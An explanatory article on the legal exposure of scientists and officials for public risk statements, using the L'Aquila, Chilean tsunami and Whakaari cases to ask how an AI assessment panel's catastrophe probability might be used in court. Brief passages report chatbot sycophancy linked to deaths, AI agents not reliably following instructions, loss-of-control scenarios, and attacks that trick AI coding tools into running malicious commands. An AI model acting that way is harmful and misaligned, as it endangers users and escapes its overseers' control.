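# Legal exposure of scientists and governments for official risk statements

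## What official risk statements are and how they reach a court

An official risk statement is a public statement about a danger by a person or body with a government or intergovernmental mandate. A volcano observatory makes one when it raises its alert level, and so does a food agency when it declares a sweetener safe at ordinary doses. Governments also appoint panels of experts, called assessment panels, to review the science on a danger and report back, and these panels do much of this work. A judge may have to read such a statement years later, usually because people have since died or lost money.

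Legal exposure for risk statements has become a practical concern in artificial intelligence. An assessment panel might be deciding whether to publish a catastrophe probability, which is the chance of an AI-caused disaster of a stated size within a stated period, such as 5% by 2040. The panel would need to consider who could be sued over it. That includes companies and governments that had no part in writing the estimate, because lawyers can use the published number against them. A lawsuit can also harm an author even if it fails.

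### Three kinds of exposure

An official risk statement can err in two directions, and either error can lead people to blame whoever issued it. A false reassurance understates a danger that materialises, harming people who stayed put or kept using a product. A false alarm overstates a danger that does not materialise, and the complaint comes from those who paid for an evacuation or lost sales.

Probabilities complicate both complaints, because a disaster that follows a 5 per cent forecast does not show that the forecast was wrong. If a body correctly assigns 5 per cent to each of twenty independent dangers, the chance that at least one of them happens is about 64 per cent, so even a perfect forecaster should expect anger from survivors. A careful court would therefore have to examine how the panel arrived at its figure. A disaster that ended organised society would also end litigation, so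 the claims worth planning for concern smaller events, such as a pathogen release that kills thousands.

In the second kind of exposure, the defendant is someone who read the statement or should have. Injured people often need to show that a company or ministry knew of a danger, and a public document from an official body is an easy way to do it. When UN Secretary-General António Guterres presented the first report of the UN's scientific panel on AI in July 2026, he said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, *‘The science is here’*). He was making a political point, but a claimant's lawyer could make the same argument in a pleading. Against a state, the lawyer would argue that it failed in due diligence, the duty to take reasonable measures against harm that the state knows of or should know of.

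Official risk statements can matter in court before any catastrophe occurs. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which Guterres was presenting, links sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users whether or not they are right, to severe mental health incidents, including documented deaths. It also describes lawsuits in which claimants allege that companion chatbots contributed to suicides. A company that faces such a claim over events after July 2026 will find it harder to argue that it did not know of the risk.

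The third kind is legal or political pressure on the authors. Opponents can demand drafts and e-mails by subpoena (a court-backed order to produce documents or testify), sue for defamation, or persuade a government to impose sanctions. Even if they fail, responding can take up a year of a scientist's time. A number would probably give them more to request than a sentence with "may" in it, because they could ask for each member's estimate, the rule for combining the estimates, and the draft in which the figure changed. The UN panel's leaders already worry about politics. According to an automatic transcript of the launch briefing, which the United Nations does not treat as an official record, one of the two co-chairs told reporters that policy recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized". A probability is not a recommendation, but people whose business depends on the answer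 may see little difference.

### The legal ideas, on a frozen lake

The example of a frozen lake illustrates the concepts that recur in these cases. A town council employs a warden who tells skaters each morning whether the ice is safe.

Negligence is a breach of a duty to take reasonable care that causes harm to someone whom the duty protects. A warden who says the ice is safe without drilling a test hole is probably negligent towards a skater who falls through. A warden who drilled in all the usual places but missed a warm spring was wrong but not negligent, so the skater's family has no claim. Criminal negligence is carelessness that the state punishes. A clear example is a warden who watches two people fall through the ice and waves a school party onto it an hour later. Legal systems draw the line between civil and criminal carelessness in different places, so the same statement may lead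 to a civil claim in one country and a prosecution in another.

The claimant must also prove causation, meaning that the warden's conduct made the difference. A skater who never heard the announcement, or who would have gone out anyway, has no case over it, however reckless it was. This requirement makes it harder to sue over a statement made to the whole public. Suing over a catastrophe probability would be harder still, because the claimant would have to trace the harm from the number to a minister or company that became less cautious after reading it, then to an AI system, and finally to the victims.

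A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that kind of harm. Official risk statements matter to third parties largely because they can make a harm foreseeable. For example, a council responsible for a lake can foresee that thin ice will break, but it would not foresee an unexploded wartime bomb on the lake bed until a government surveyor published a map of unexploded bombs. The council's legal position changes when the map is published.

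Failure to warn is a claim that a producer or authority knew, or should have known, of a danger and did not tell the people facing it. A shop that rents out skates could face such a claim if it learns that a batch of blades snaps in hard frost and doesn't tell its customers. Saying nothing does not always protect an official body either. That depends largely on whether the law gives the body a duty to speak, and to whom.

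Admissibility decides whether a court may consider the warden's notebook at all, and weight is how much the notebook counts once the court does. An entry in the warden's own hand from that morning, "ice poor by the jetty", would count heavily against the council, but a second-hand remark from a neighbour would count for little. Admissibility also depends on what the lawyer wants to prove. In common-law courts, a document that a judge would not accept as proof that the ice was thin may still be admitted as proof that somebody had told the council so.

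Scientists distinguish hazard, the capacity to cause harm, from risk, the chance of harm at a given exposure. Deep water under ice is the same hazard whether the ice is crowded with skaters or empty, but when nobody is on the ice, the risk is nil. Lawyers and journalists often confuse the two, and so turn a finding that something *can* kill into a claim that it probably will.

Calibrated language is a set of terms that each stand for a fixed range of probabilities. If a council defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66 per cent, a warden's statement that "the ice will likely hold" allows for up to a 34 per cent chance that it will not. A parent who took the statement as a promise misread it. Without the scale, the parent and the warden could dispute what "likely" meant, and a judge would have to decide.

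### Where the AI assessments stand

Two international assessments currently count as official risk statements on advanced AI. The first comes from a panel that the UN General Assembly created in 2025, appointing 40 experts for three-year terms. They took up their posts in February 2026, first met in March and published their report on 1 July. Their central warning is that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and effective risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The panel describes a severe and worsening danger but gives no probability of catastrophe and no probability range for "may".

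The panel was willing to publish figures, including a success rate of up to 84 per cent for attacks that trick AI coding tools into running malicious commands, and a median expert forecast for AI and American productivity growth by 2030 (roughly 1.2 per cent a year). It gave no figure for the risk of biological weapons from non-state actors, and listed the actual extent of that risk among the things that science still understands poorly. Its mandate excludes military AI, so any probability of catastrophe it gave would leave out a route that many readers would assume it covered, and a lawyer on either side could exploit the mismatch.

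At the report's launch, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said that science currently "cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow (United Nations press release, 2026). The nearest passage in the report is narrower. It says there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act on their own with software tools, will follow instructions. The difference would matter in court because Bengio's remark to the press was his own, while forty members put their names to the report in broad agreement. Their status as UN "experts on mission" gives them some immunity for what they write in that role.

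Maria Ressa, the journalist who is the other co-chair, told reporters that the findings were "the minimum we all agree on", according to the United Nations transcript. If so, the text leans towards understatement by design. A claimant would argue that governments had been told at least this much. In a complaint of false reassurance, however, the understatement would count against the authors.

The panel's next full opportunity to give a numerical estimate is its first comprehensive report, which the United Nations promised for 2027 in its press release. The panel may also issue shorter thematic briefs before then.

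The other assessment is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), published in February. It is the second in a series that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio chairs this one too, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. Neither the executive summary nor the section on loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way back, gives a probability of catastrophe. The report says expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly": some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others take outcomes as bad as human extinction seriously. It also cautions that including a risk in the chapter does not necessarily mean the risk is likely or severe.

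They did print forecasters' estimates on a related question, the chance that AI progress would soon speed up so much that six years of advances, like those from 2018 to 2024, would fit into two. The median was 20 per cent among specialists in AI forecasting and 8 per cent among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction. Estimates rose to 18 per cent if AI systems outdo human researchers on month-long projects. So an official body can publish a probability by reporting who gave it and what the question was. This is legally attractive because a correctly reported median stays true whatever happens afterwards, while "we put the chance at 20 per cent" commits the speaker to a judgement that a court could examine. It may protect the body less than it seems to, since readers tend to attribute the number to whoever printed it.

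A risk statement could give false reassurance even if it contains no numbers. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the report that current systems lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control. They then added that the systems were improving in relevant areas, and they drew on evidence published before December 2025. A reader who quotes only the first statement a year or two later will be citing an official assurance of safety that Bengio and colleagues never gave.

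Law also affects what the assessors can find out. According to the same report, researchers may inadvertently break national security laws or the weapons conventions by testing how much AI helps people build biological or chemical weapons, or by publishing the results. Many therefore test harmless substitute tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Any estimate of the probability of an AI-assisted pandemic would rest partly on evidence limited by fear of legal trouble.

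### What each kind of evidence can show

A panel can't determine how exposed it would be from any single method. Surveys are the most direct way to learn from the people concerned, but scientists who report softening their wording for fear of lawsuits may not do so in practice. Comparing the texts that an agency published before and after a famous trial avoids relying on self-reports, but agencies change their wording for many reasons.

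Experiments can isolate the effect of a risk estimate on verdicts. Researchers give two groups of volunteers the same case file, except that the defendant had read an estimate of 1 in 1,000 in one version and 1 in 10 in the other. If the volunteers were assigned at random and the groups are large enough, a difference in their verdicts comes from the estimate. But volunteers who spend twenty minutes on a summary have a very different experience from jurors who sit for weeks in the same room as the bereaved, so the direction of an effect is more likely to carry over to a real courtroom than its size.

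Legal analysis works out how existing rules would apply to a new situation such as an AI disaster, but a judge may reject even a very good analysis. Court judgments are a firmer guide, and their reasoning often shows which fact decided the case, though a ruling under one country's law may have no force in another.

Trials make the deepest impression on advisers and are the easiest evidence to misread. The prosecution of Italian risk advisers after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake proves that such a case is possible. Trials alone cannot show how often such cases occur, because nobody counts the official statements that led to no claim, and claims that settle early may leave no public trace. Three prosecutions would be a rate of 1 per cent if there were 300 comparable statements, but 0.001 per cent if there were 300,000.

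## The L'Aquila trial of Italian risk advisers

On 22 October 2012 a judge in L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, sentenced seven advisers to six years in prison over what they had said about the danger of an earthquake. Three years later Italy's highest court cleared six of them and upheld a shorter sentence for the seventh, a civil protection official who had reassured people on television. The courts disagreed about whether to judge the false reassurance against official advisers' legal duties or the science of the day.

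### From the first tremors to the earthquake

By the spring of 2009, small earthquakes had been shaking the L'Aquila area for months. Seismologists call a series of tremors with no main shock a swarm. According to Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed*, the strongest tremors were around magnitude 2.5 until 30 March, when one reached 4.1. People were already anxious. Giampaolo Giuliani, a local technician, was predicting a major earthquake from his measurements of radon, a gas that seeps out of rock. Geologists rejected his method, but the media spread his warnings.

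Guido Bertolaso, who headed the national Civil Protection Department, responded by convening the Major Risks Commission, the government's scientific advisory body on disasters. His department promised citizens all the available information and said it had raised no alarm. But in a phone call that investigators were recording, Bertolaso told a regional official that the commission's meeting would "silence any imbecile straight away" and calm people's worries, according to Blitz Quotidiano, an Italian news site. He called the meeting a media operation.

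The experts met for an hour on the evening of 31 March. Franco Barberi, a volcanologist and the Commission's acting president, led the discussion. The other participants were Enzo Boschi, head of the national geophysics institute (INGV); Giulio Selvaggi, head of the national earthquake centre; the geophysicist Claudio Eva; the earthquake engineers Gian Michele Calvi and Mauro Dolce; and Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the Civil Protection Department. The mayor and other local officials sat in on the meeting. Boschi said that a shock as strong as the one that struck the city in 1703 was improbable in the short term, although nobody could rule it out absolutely. Barberi concluded that there was no reason to treat a series of small tremors as a precursor to a large one.

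De Bernardinis had recorded a television interview a few hours before the meeting, and the station broadcast it afterward, so viewers could easily take it for the experts' verdict. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* quotes him as saying that "the scientific community tells me there is no danger", because the tremors were steadily discharging energy. Most experts consider that idea false, according to Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union. Small tremors also release too little energy for this to work. Seismic energy rises about 32-fold with each unit of magnitude, so it would take some half a million tremors of magnitude 2.5 to release as much energy as one earthquake of magnitude 6.3.

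The experts' conclusions, including that the seismic hazard around L'Aquila was among the highest in Italy, became public only after the disaster, according to EPS News' *The L'Aquila sentences* (2015). Until then, people had to rely on the interview and a press conference. EPS News wrote that the press conference took place without the scientists, but the prosecution said that Barberi had sat beside De Bernardinis.

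A magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 3.32 am on 6 April. It killed 309 people, injured about 1,600 and left some 40,000 homeless.

### A charge about duties

Residents of L'Aquila filed a complaint that August. The prosecutor, Fabio Picuti, charged all seven men with manslaughter and causing injury through carelessness. His indictment named 37 of the dead and five injured survivors who he alleged had stayed indoors because of what the seven said. Marco Billi, the trial judge, held 31 hearings over thirteen months and explained his decision in the Tribunale di L'Aquila's *Motivazione* (2012).

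Billi asked whether seven public officials with scientific expertise had carried out the risk analysis that civil protection law required of them, and whether they had informed people clearly, correctly and completely. Newspapers around the world described the case as a trial of scientists for failing to predict an earthquake, a description he rejected several times. He accepted that nobody can forecast the day, place and size of an earthquake, and wrote that the experts had no duty to sound an alarm or evacuate the city. To avoid hindsight, he said he would judge the meeting only by what the participants knew on 31 March.

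Barberi's lawyer, Francesco Petrelli, objected to this test. He argued that because the charge included incompetence, Billi could convict only if the experts had contradicted established science. Billi replied that his standard was legal rather than scientific, and that he did not need to compare their statements with accepted science. The outcome of the appeal would depend on whether that comparison was necessary.

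Billi used a standard formula, in which risk is the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure, to set out what a proper analysis would have covered. The experts could not know the chance of a large shock that week, but they knew a lot about the buildings. A census directed by Barberi rated 555 of 752 masonry buildings surveyed in L'Aquila as having medium to high vulnerability. In 2007 Barberi, Boschi and Bertolaso had written that a repeat of the city's worst historical earthquake would kill between 4,000 and 14,500 people. Yet participants at the meeting discussed damage to fragile parts such as false ceilings, chimneys and cornices. The mayor repeated this to reporters afterwards, saying there should be absolutely no risk to structures.

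Billi thought the discussion of the swarm contradicted itself. If science could not predict earthquakes, he reasoned, it also could not firmly rule out that these tremors were a warning sign. Selvaggi had told the meeting that smaller shocks had preceded some recent earthquakes by days or weeks, although many other sequences had not led to a larger one. He also presented a document recording that foreshocks had sometimes preceded the region's strongest earthquakes, such as those of 1461 and 1703. Barberi mentioned neither point in his conclusion.

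Billi also criticized Boschi for calling a strong shock "improbable" while adding that nobody could exclude it absolutely. He called this a banal commonplace and mere filler, and complained that Boschi gave listeners no way to begin quantifying the improbability. Billi, a criminal judge, thus held against Boschi the kind of vague wording, such as "unlikely", that a panel might choose over a number because it seems safer in court. With calibrated language, the mayor would have known whether Boschi meant one chance in ten or one in ten thousand, which would have met at least part of Billi's objection.

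The prosecution had asked for four-year sentences, but Billi imposed six years. He wrote, as quoted in Physics World, that the experts' guilt was "particularly high" because they had consciously and uncritically taken part in Bertolaso's media operation.

### The 1995 paper

Billi also used one of Boschi's own papers against him. *Forecasting Where Larger Crustal Earthquakes Are Likely to Occur in Italy* (Boschi, Gasperini and Mulargia, 1995) estimated the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 5.9 or more in twenty Italian regions. For the L'Aquila region, it gave a probability of virtually 1 within 5, 20 and 100 years. At the meeting fourteen years later, Boschi called a strong shock improbable in the short term, and Billi found no sign that he had mentioned the paper. Billi wrote that Boschi had disavowed himself by saying the opposite of what he had published.

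The number is less damning than it sounds because it was based on only three large earthquakes. The historical catalogue for the region placed them almost exactly 61 years apart, the last in 1762. Boschi and colleagues assumed that in regions with such regular histories, the chance of another earthquake grew with the time since the last one. Their model put the next one at about 1823, with a margin of error of only two years. By 1995 it was about 170 years overdue, so the model treated it as a certainty, as it would have in 1850.

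Such a long gap is at least as good a reason to doubt that the earthquakes recur regularly. Boschi and colleagues advised prudence because they had data on so few earthquakes, and suggested that the gap might be a sign of clustering, in which groups of earthquakes are separated by long quiet periods. Billi quoted their sentence about regular spacing but left out the next one, which advises prudence. The predicted earthquake did not occur within the five-year window, which ended in 2000. Whether the 2009 earthquake fulfilled even the 20-year forecast is debatable, because it measured 6.3 in moment magnitude but 5.8 in local magnitude, the scale to which the paper converted historical earthquakes.

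Better evidence came from maps that INGV had kept on its website since 2005. In the edition of 1 January 2009, L'Aquila had a 15 per cent chance of an earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more within ten years, and the second-highest probability density among 51 points across Italy. Spread evenly over the decade, that is about a 1 in 3,200 chance in any given week. Boschi could therefore truthfully say that a strong earthquake was improbable in the short term, even though a family in an old stone house had good reason to worry about the decade. Billi complained that nobody weighed these figures properly at a meeting about risk, though he did not claim that they justified an alarm.

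Members of an AI assessment panel could face similar questions if they had published their own estimates of the risk of catastrophe before signing a milder joint text. A lawyer would compare the two, and might quote the earlier paper without its caveats.

### Proving that words kept people indoors

Manslaughter also required proof of causation. The victims were killed by falling masonry, so the prosecution had to show that the experts had influenced where they slept. Lawyers call this psychological causation, and it is hard to prove when the person who made the decision has died.

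Billi considered the victims household by household. Relatives and survivors testified about why each victim had stayed at home on the night of 5 April, despite months of tremors. Many families in L'Aquila had a custom, handed down over generations, of taking precautions after a strong tremor instead of staying in bed. Billi concluded from the testimony that the reassurance had overcome an "instinctive and ancestral" fear of earthquakes and led people to abandon the custom.

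The judge did not accept every account. The headings of his judgment show that he found a causal link for 29 deaths and four injuries, but not for eight deaths and one injury. Nine of the victims in the indictment died in one apartment block in Via Campo di Fossa, and he found the link for six of them. In the student residence, he found it for four injured students but not for the injured night porter, who was there on duty.

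Testimony of this kind covers one person's decision at a time, but Italian criminal courts also look for a general rule that connects cause to effect, as toxicology connects a poison to a death. *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale* (Crispi, 2018) traces how the two courts supplied such a rule. At trial, Billi used the theory of "social representations" from social psychology, which holds that people understand an unfamiliar danger through shared images that trusted authorities help to form. The appeal judges relied on maxims of experience, which are generalisations from everyday life. One such maxim would be that frightened people tend to believe an official who speaks in the name of science.

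Neither approach shows how often a reassurance changes what people do, so the evidence depends heavily on the relatives' memories. Many of the relatives were claiming damages in the same trial, and all of them were recalling a victim's reasons already knowing that the victim had died. The defence argued on appeal that no clear link had been proved between the meeting and residents' behaviour. The judges partly disagreed, and the final judgment accepted this method of proof. But the method worked for a message to one city about a choice its residents faced that same week, and people given a probability of global catastrophe would not be facing a similarly immediate choice.

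### The appeal court separates scientists from officials

On 10 November 2014 three appeal judges acquitted the six experts. They convicted De Bernardinis over 13 of the 29 deaths, cleared him over the other 16, and reduced his sentence to a suspended term of two years. Their 389-page explanation became public the following February. *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated* (Cartlidge 2015), a report for *Science*, says the judges attacked nearly every part of Billi's reasoning except his finding that official reassurances had kept some victims indoors.

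The judges first considered what standard to apply. In their view, the law defined the duties of Commission members too vaguely for a court to base guilt on the statute, as Picuti and Billi had done. They thought the experts should be judged on how well they had followed the science of the time, which was close to what Petrelli had argued at the trial. Crispi draws a related distinction, treating the statute's articles on forecasting and prevention as precautionary provisions rather than specific rules of care that a person can break.

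They also doubted that the statute applied to the meeting. Cavallo (2015), a commentator who sides with the defendants, quotes their finding that the gathering satisfied none of the legal criteria for a Commission meeting. Only four of the Commission's members attended, according to EPS News. The finding matters to any panel whose members brief ministers informally, because the duties and legal protections that attach to a formal session may not apply to an informal briefing.

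The appeal judges held De Bernardinis alone responsible for the reassurance and found him guilty of negligence and imprudence. Before hearing the experts, he had promoted the idea that the tremors were helpfully discharging energy. Barberi had raised the idea during the meeting, and Billi blamed the others for failing to contradict it. The appeal judges disagreed, reasoning that the experts could not be accountable for something they never discussed.

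Their narrower view of the offence probably explains the split between 13 deaths and 16. Billi had treated the meeting and the interviews as one message from all seven men, so a relative's evidence about any part of it could count. Once only De Bernardinis's own statements were culpable, the court needed evidence that his words had reached each victim and changed what that victim did. Many relatives said that the remark about energy had persuaded their families that they were safe.

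To apply a scientific standard, the judges had to decide what the science was in March 2009. They held that scientists then had no reason to think the swarm had raised the risk of a major earthquake, and that scientists had taken the triggering of large earthquakes by small ones seriously only since L'Aquila. By that reasoning, the 1995 probability carries little weight, because Boschi and colleagues calculated it from centuries of large earthquakes, without considering any swarm.

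Francesco Mulargia, a Bologna seismologist and member of the Major Risks Commission who had written the 1995 paper with Boschi, told Cartlidge that the judges were scientifically wrong. He said that ninety-nine swarms in a hundred lead to no major earthquake, but that a swarm is still an important warning sign. If one reads his remark as a 1 per cent chance over the following week, the danger in L'Aquila was some thirty times its ordinary level, though a disaster was still very unlikely. An expert who says only that a disaster is very unlikely leaves out the increase in danger, which residents who could easily leave town might want to know about. The introduction to the 1995 paper also seems to conflict with the court's history of the science, since it cites earlier work in which earthquakes cluster over short periods, including in foreshocks and swarms. That work suggests that the appeal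 judges dated the idea of short-term clustering too late, though it does not prove that the experts should have raised the odds in 2009.

The Court of Cassation, which reviews only points of law, ended the criminal case on 20 November 2015. INGV records that the court rejected every appeal by the prosecutor and the civil parties against the six acquittals, and Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reported that it upheld De Bernardinis's conviction. The court filed its reasons in March 2016. Cavallo (2016) notes that it had needed ten hours of discussion to reach a result that looked like a foregone conclusion. Lawyers then debated the ruling in terms of *colpa informativa*, or fault in giving information, in the round table *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico* (Amato, Amato and colleagues, 2016).

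Bertolaso, who had called the meeting to calm the public, stood trial separately. A court acquitted him on 30 September 2016, finding no crime in the recorded phone call (AGI, 2016). His deputy, who had spoken on camera, still had a criminal record.

### What the families, the prosecutors and the scientists made of it

Relatives and residents shouted "shame" when they heard the appeal verdict, and some said the Italian state had acquitted itself. Blitz Quotidiano reported that Attilio Cecchini, a lawyer for the victims, complained to reporters that the court had made De Bernardinis the only scapegoat. Romolo Como, who led the prosecution on appeal, had expected lighter sentences but not such a complete acquittal. He told Eos that there were solid legal arguments against all seven, and that it was "simplistic" to hold only De Bernardinis and his department responsible for public communication.

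The families' case was stronger than its reputation abroad. Several of the experts had published alarming figures about L'Aquila's buildings or its earthquake risk. They travelled there for a meeting that officials had called to calm a frightened city, and a reassuring message then circulated for almost a week. The families were disappointed after the final ruling, but one relative told reporters that De Bernardinis's conviction gave them strength, Blitz Quotidiano reported.

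The scientists believed they were being prosecuted for an opinion. Petrelli said that Barberi never understood why he was on trial for a risk assessment that everyone had recognised as correct. Selvaggi told the appeal court that he had shown the meeting a map with L'Aquila in purple, the colour for the highest hazard, and that he would say the same again. He was glad to be acquitted but said there was "nothing to celebrate", because the city's pain remained.

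Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey took a position between the two. She told Physics World that it was appropriate to acquit the scientists and convict the man who had played down the risk in public, but she did not think seismologists should feel vindicated. She said a technically correct prediction is not a good one if people do not use it correctly, and scientists must take responsibility for how others communicate their findings. The purple map illustrates her point, because the people who needed it were at home watching De Bernardinis.

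The final outcome shifts much of the criminal risk from the panel members who write an assessment to whoever simplifies it. A spokesperson who turns "we found no evidence that the danger has grown" into "the experts say there is no danger" would be in roughly De Bernardinis's position. The ruling less clearly protects other members who hear the simplified version and don't correct it, since the appeal judges excused the six partly because they had never discussed the idea De Bernardinis voiced.

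### Compensation and the law after the trial

In Italy, victims of a crime can claim damages within the criminal trial. Sixty-eight parties did so in L'Aquila, including the city, and 53 of them also claimed against the Prime Minister's office as the body answerable for the defendants. Judge Billi ordered compensation in principle, with provisional payments before the full amounts were set. The acquittals of the six experts removed the basis for holding them liable in those proceedings.

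Other families sued over the buildings. In October 2022 newspapers reported a civil ruling by the court in L'Aquila on the collapse of an apartment block in which 24 people had died. The judge held that some of the victims were partly at fault because they had not left the building after two very strong shocks, according to VelvetMag (2022). L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, per il giudice le vittime sono morte al 30%* (2022) put the victims' share of the fault at 30 per cent, which would normally reduce damages by the same proportion, and noted that the ruling could still be appealed.

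The ruling is hard to reconcile with De Bernardinis's conviction, as L'Indipendente implied by recalling that he had received a prison sentence for reassuring the same citizens. The criminal courts had found that people stayed indoors because an official persuaded them it was safe, and now a civil judge called staying indoors careless. Both findings could be right if they concerned different people, or if the shocks that night should have outweighed what residents had heard the week before. But it is reasonable to rely on an official's assurance of safety, so a claimant in such a case would want that assurance in evidence. A published warning would instead help the defendant. If a panel had put a high probability on a particular kind of AI failure, a company could argue that a customer who relied on the system anyway should bear part of the loss.

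The appeal judges found the statutory duties of risk advisers too vague to enforce through the criminal law, a problem that only legislators could solve. A clearer statute would protect careful advisers who followed it and give prosecutors the specific rule that Picuti lacked. The Italian Senate's bill *DDL S. 2123* was more cautious, proposing a parliamentary inquiry into the earthquake and the Commission's conduct. It went to a committee for examination in January 2016. In early 2015 the OECD's Global Science Forum, an intergovernmental body on science policy, was finishing a study of scientific advice. EPS News expected the study to recommend transparent rules on the respective responsibilities of scientists and decision-makers, and on how they speak to the public.

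## Other criminal and civil cases over official warnings

Besides the L'Aquila case, prosecutors, regulators and investigating judges in Chile, New Zealand and Spain have pursued people and agencies over what they told the public, or failed to tell it, about a natural danger. None of these cases has ended with a scientist convicted for misjudging the science. Governments have paid most of the money, some after a false reassurance and others because they had raised an alarm.

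### Chile's tsunami alert

A magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck central Chile at 3.34 am on 27 February 2010. The navy's hydrographic service, SHOA, decided whether to issue a tsunami alert, and the interior ministry's emergency office, ONEMI, had to pass any alert on to the civil authorities and the public. Both sides' accounts of the night appear in the judgment from a later damages suit, *Figueroa/Fisco de Chile, Consejo de Defensa del Estado* (30º Juzgado Civil de Santiago, 2022).

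SHOA's duty officer radioed an alert to ONEMI at 3.51. The operator acknowledged it and asked for a fax, which arrived at 4.07. ONEMI's duty chief did not pass the alert on. The authorities cancelled it at 5.10. More waves hit Talcahuano and Dichato at about 5.30, 6.00 and 6.40, according to the state's own table of arrival times.

The same table shows why some families had a much better case than others. The first wave reached Constitución at about 3.49, two minutes before SHOA's radio call, so even a perfect relay could not have warned anyone there of it. On Robinson Crusoe Island, more than 670 km out in the Pacific, the first wave arrived at about 4.25, 34 minutes after ONEMI learned of the alert.

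An hour after Chile's 2010 earthquake, Patricio Rosende, the under-secretary of the interior, dismissed on national television "absolutely, the possibility of a tsunami", according to Americas Quarterly's *Chile's Tsunami and the Courtroom Battle*. The waves killed 156 people and left 25 missing. Prosecutors charged eight officials with negligent homicide, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *8 charged with negligence after calling off 2010 Chilean tsunami warning*. The offence carried at most about three years in prison, and the defendants blamed one another's agencies for the failure, according to AS/COA's version of *Chile's Tsunami and the Courtroom Battle*.

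A court convicted only Osvaldo Malfanti, the duty chief who had received the fax. Written instructions obliged him to send the alert to the civil authorities and, as the most senior person on duty at ONEMI, to declare a red alert. He did neither, and his offence did not depend on any judgment about seismology. Six others, including Rosende, ONEMI's director Carmen Fernández and SHOA's head Mariano Rojas, settled. A judge agreed to suspend their case on condition that they write a letter and pay a sum that CNN Chile's *Caso Tsunami* reported as 245 million pesos, so no court ruled on their guilt.

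The deal settled little for either side, judging by headlines from the Chilean broadcaster Cooperativa (2016). Fernández's lawyer complained that the accused had become symbolic culprits. More than a hundred relatives missed the chance to speak at the hearing, many because they had nowhere to stay in Santiago.

The civil suits targeted the state. Chilean law makes the state liable for *falta de servicio*, or failure of service, when a public service does not act as it should, or acts badly or late. The state argued that courts should judge the agencies by the means they had that night. It said the earthquake had cut communications and only 8 of the 69 institutions on the alert list had received the message in reasonable time. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in the case of a woman who died on Robinson Crusoe Island, holding unanimously that the state had failed to warn the islanders,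 according to the news site Mediabanco. AFP's *Chile ordered to pay $2.7 mn to 2010 tsunami victims* (2016) reported that another court ordered the government in April 2016 to pay $2.7 million to the families of 20 victims because ONEMI had cancelled the alert despite the navy's warning.

Yet the state won when the governor of the Bío Bío region had said on the radio that no wave would come, and people who relied on that assurance were injured or killed. A divided Supreme Court rejected the resulting claims in two rulings on 29 April 2014, according to a legal commentary (Alvear, 2014). The most likely explanation for why the state had to pay for silence but not for a false assurance is that ONEMI and SHOA had a written procedure for tsunami alerts, so a judge could check their conduct minute by minute, while a governor speaking on the radio had no such procedure.

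### Whakaari: the public and the pilots

Whakaari, also called White Island, is a volcano off the coast of New Zealand where tour companies used to run day trips. It erupted on 9 December 2019, killing 22 people. WorkSafe, the workplace safety regulator, charged 13 parties, as RNZ's *Whakaari eruption* (2022) reported. Most attention outside New Zealand went to two of them: the National Emergency Management Agency (NEMA) and GNS Science, the state-owned institute that monitors the country's volcanoes and publishes their alert levels.

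WorkSafe accused NEMA of failing to communicate the volcanic risk to the public and failing to coordinate with GNS and the island's managers. The maximum fine was NZ$1.5 million. Judge Evangelos Thomas dismissed the charge in May 2022. He decided only whether WorkSafe could use a workplace safety statute to prosecute NEMA, and said explicitly that he was not deciding whether NEMA had done its job properly (Thomas, 2022, *WorkSafe New Zealand v National Emergency Management Agency*).

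The statute requires an organisation to make sure that its work does not put "other persons" at risk. WorkSafe said this covered tourists who lacked a proper warning. Thomas distinguished between harm from work activity, such as a roofer dropping a tile on a passer-by, and harm from work product, such as a tourist relying on an agency's poor risk bulletin. He held that the statute did not cover harm from work product, mainly because Parliament would have said so if it had intended that. Liability is strict, so a prosecutor need not prove intent or carelessness, and nobody may insure against the fines. Thomas thought it unlikely that legislators had used a single subsection, without any debate, to impose such a duty on every organisation whose output might endanger the public.

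GNS faced a similar charge. After the NEMA ruling, WorkSafe offered no evidence against GNS, and Thomas dismissed that charge too, according to a summary by the District Court of New Zealand (2022). WorkSafe had told NEMA there would be no charge, then changed its mind days before the deadline. It later accepted that it had no grounds, and Thomas ordered it to pay NZ$40,000 in costs, the NZ Herald reported.

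These dismissals protect forecasters less than the headlines suggested, because no court found that GNS or NEMA had communicated the risk well. Thomas also noted that Parliament or a higher court could still extend the duty. Under a statute written for public warnings, like the civil protection law Billi applied in L'Aquila, Thomas would have had to answer the question he left open.

GNS was convicted on a separate charge about the helicopter pilots who flew its staff to the island. Before each trip, GNS assessed the current risk and, where necessary, marked out zones its staff must not enter. These assessments contained far more information than its public bulletins. The pilots had to wait on the island while the scientists worked, but GNS had no formal process for sharing the assessments with them. Scientists often briefed them informally before or during a trip, without keeping records,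 and GNS accepted that some pilots probably did not get all the information.

GNS pleaded guilty in May 2023. In the sentencing notes, *WorkSafe New Zealand v Institute of Geological Nuclear Sciences Limited*, Thomas (2024) started from a fine of NZ$90,000 and deducted 20 per cent for the plea and 20 per cent for the institute's record and cooperation, leaving NZ$54,000. He accepted that an eruption was unlikely on any given day. But anyone on the island during one would very probably suffer serious harm, and a formal process would have been cheap and simple, so the low probability did not excuse GNS from passing on what it knew.

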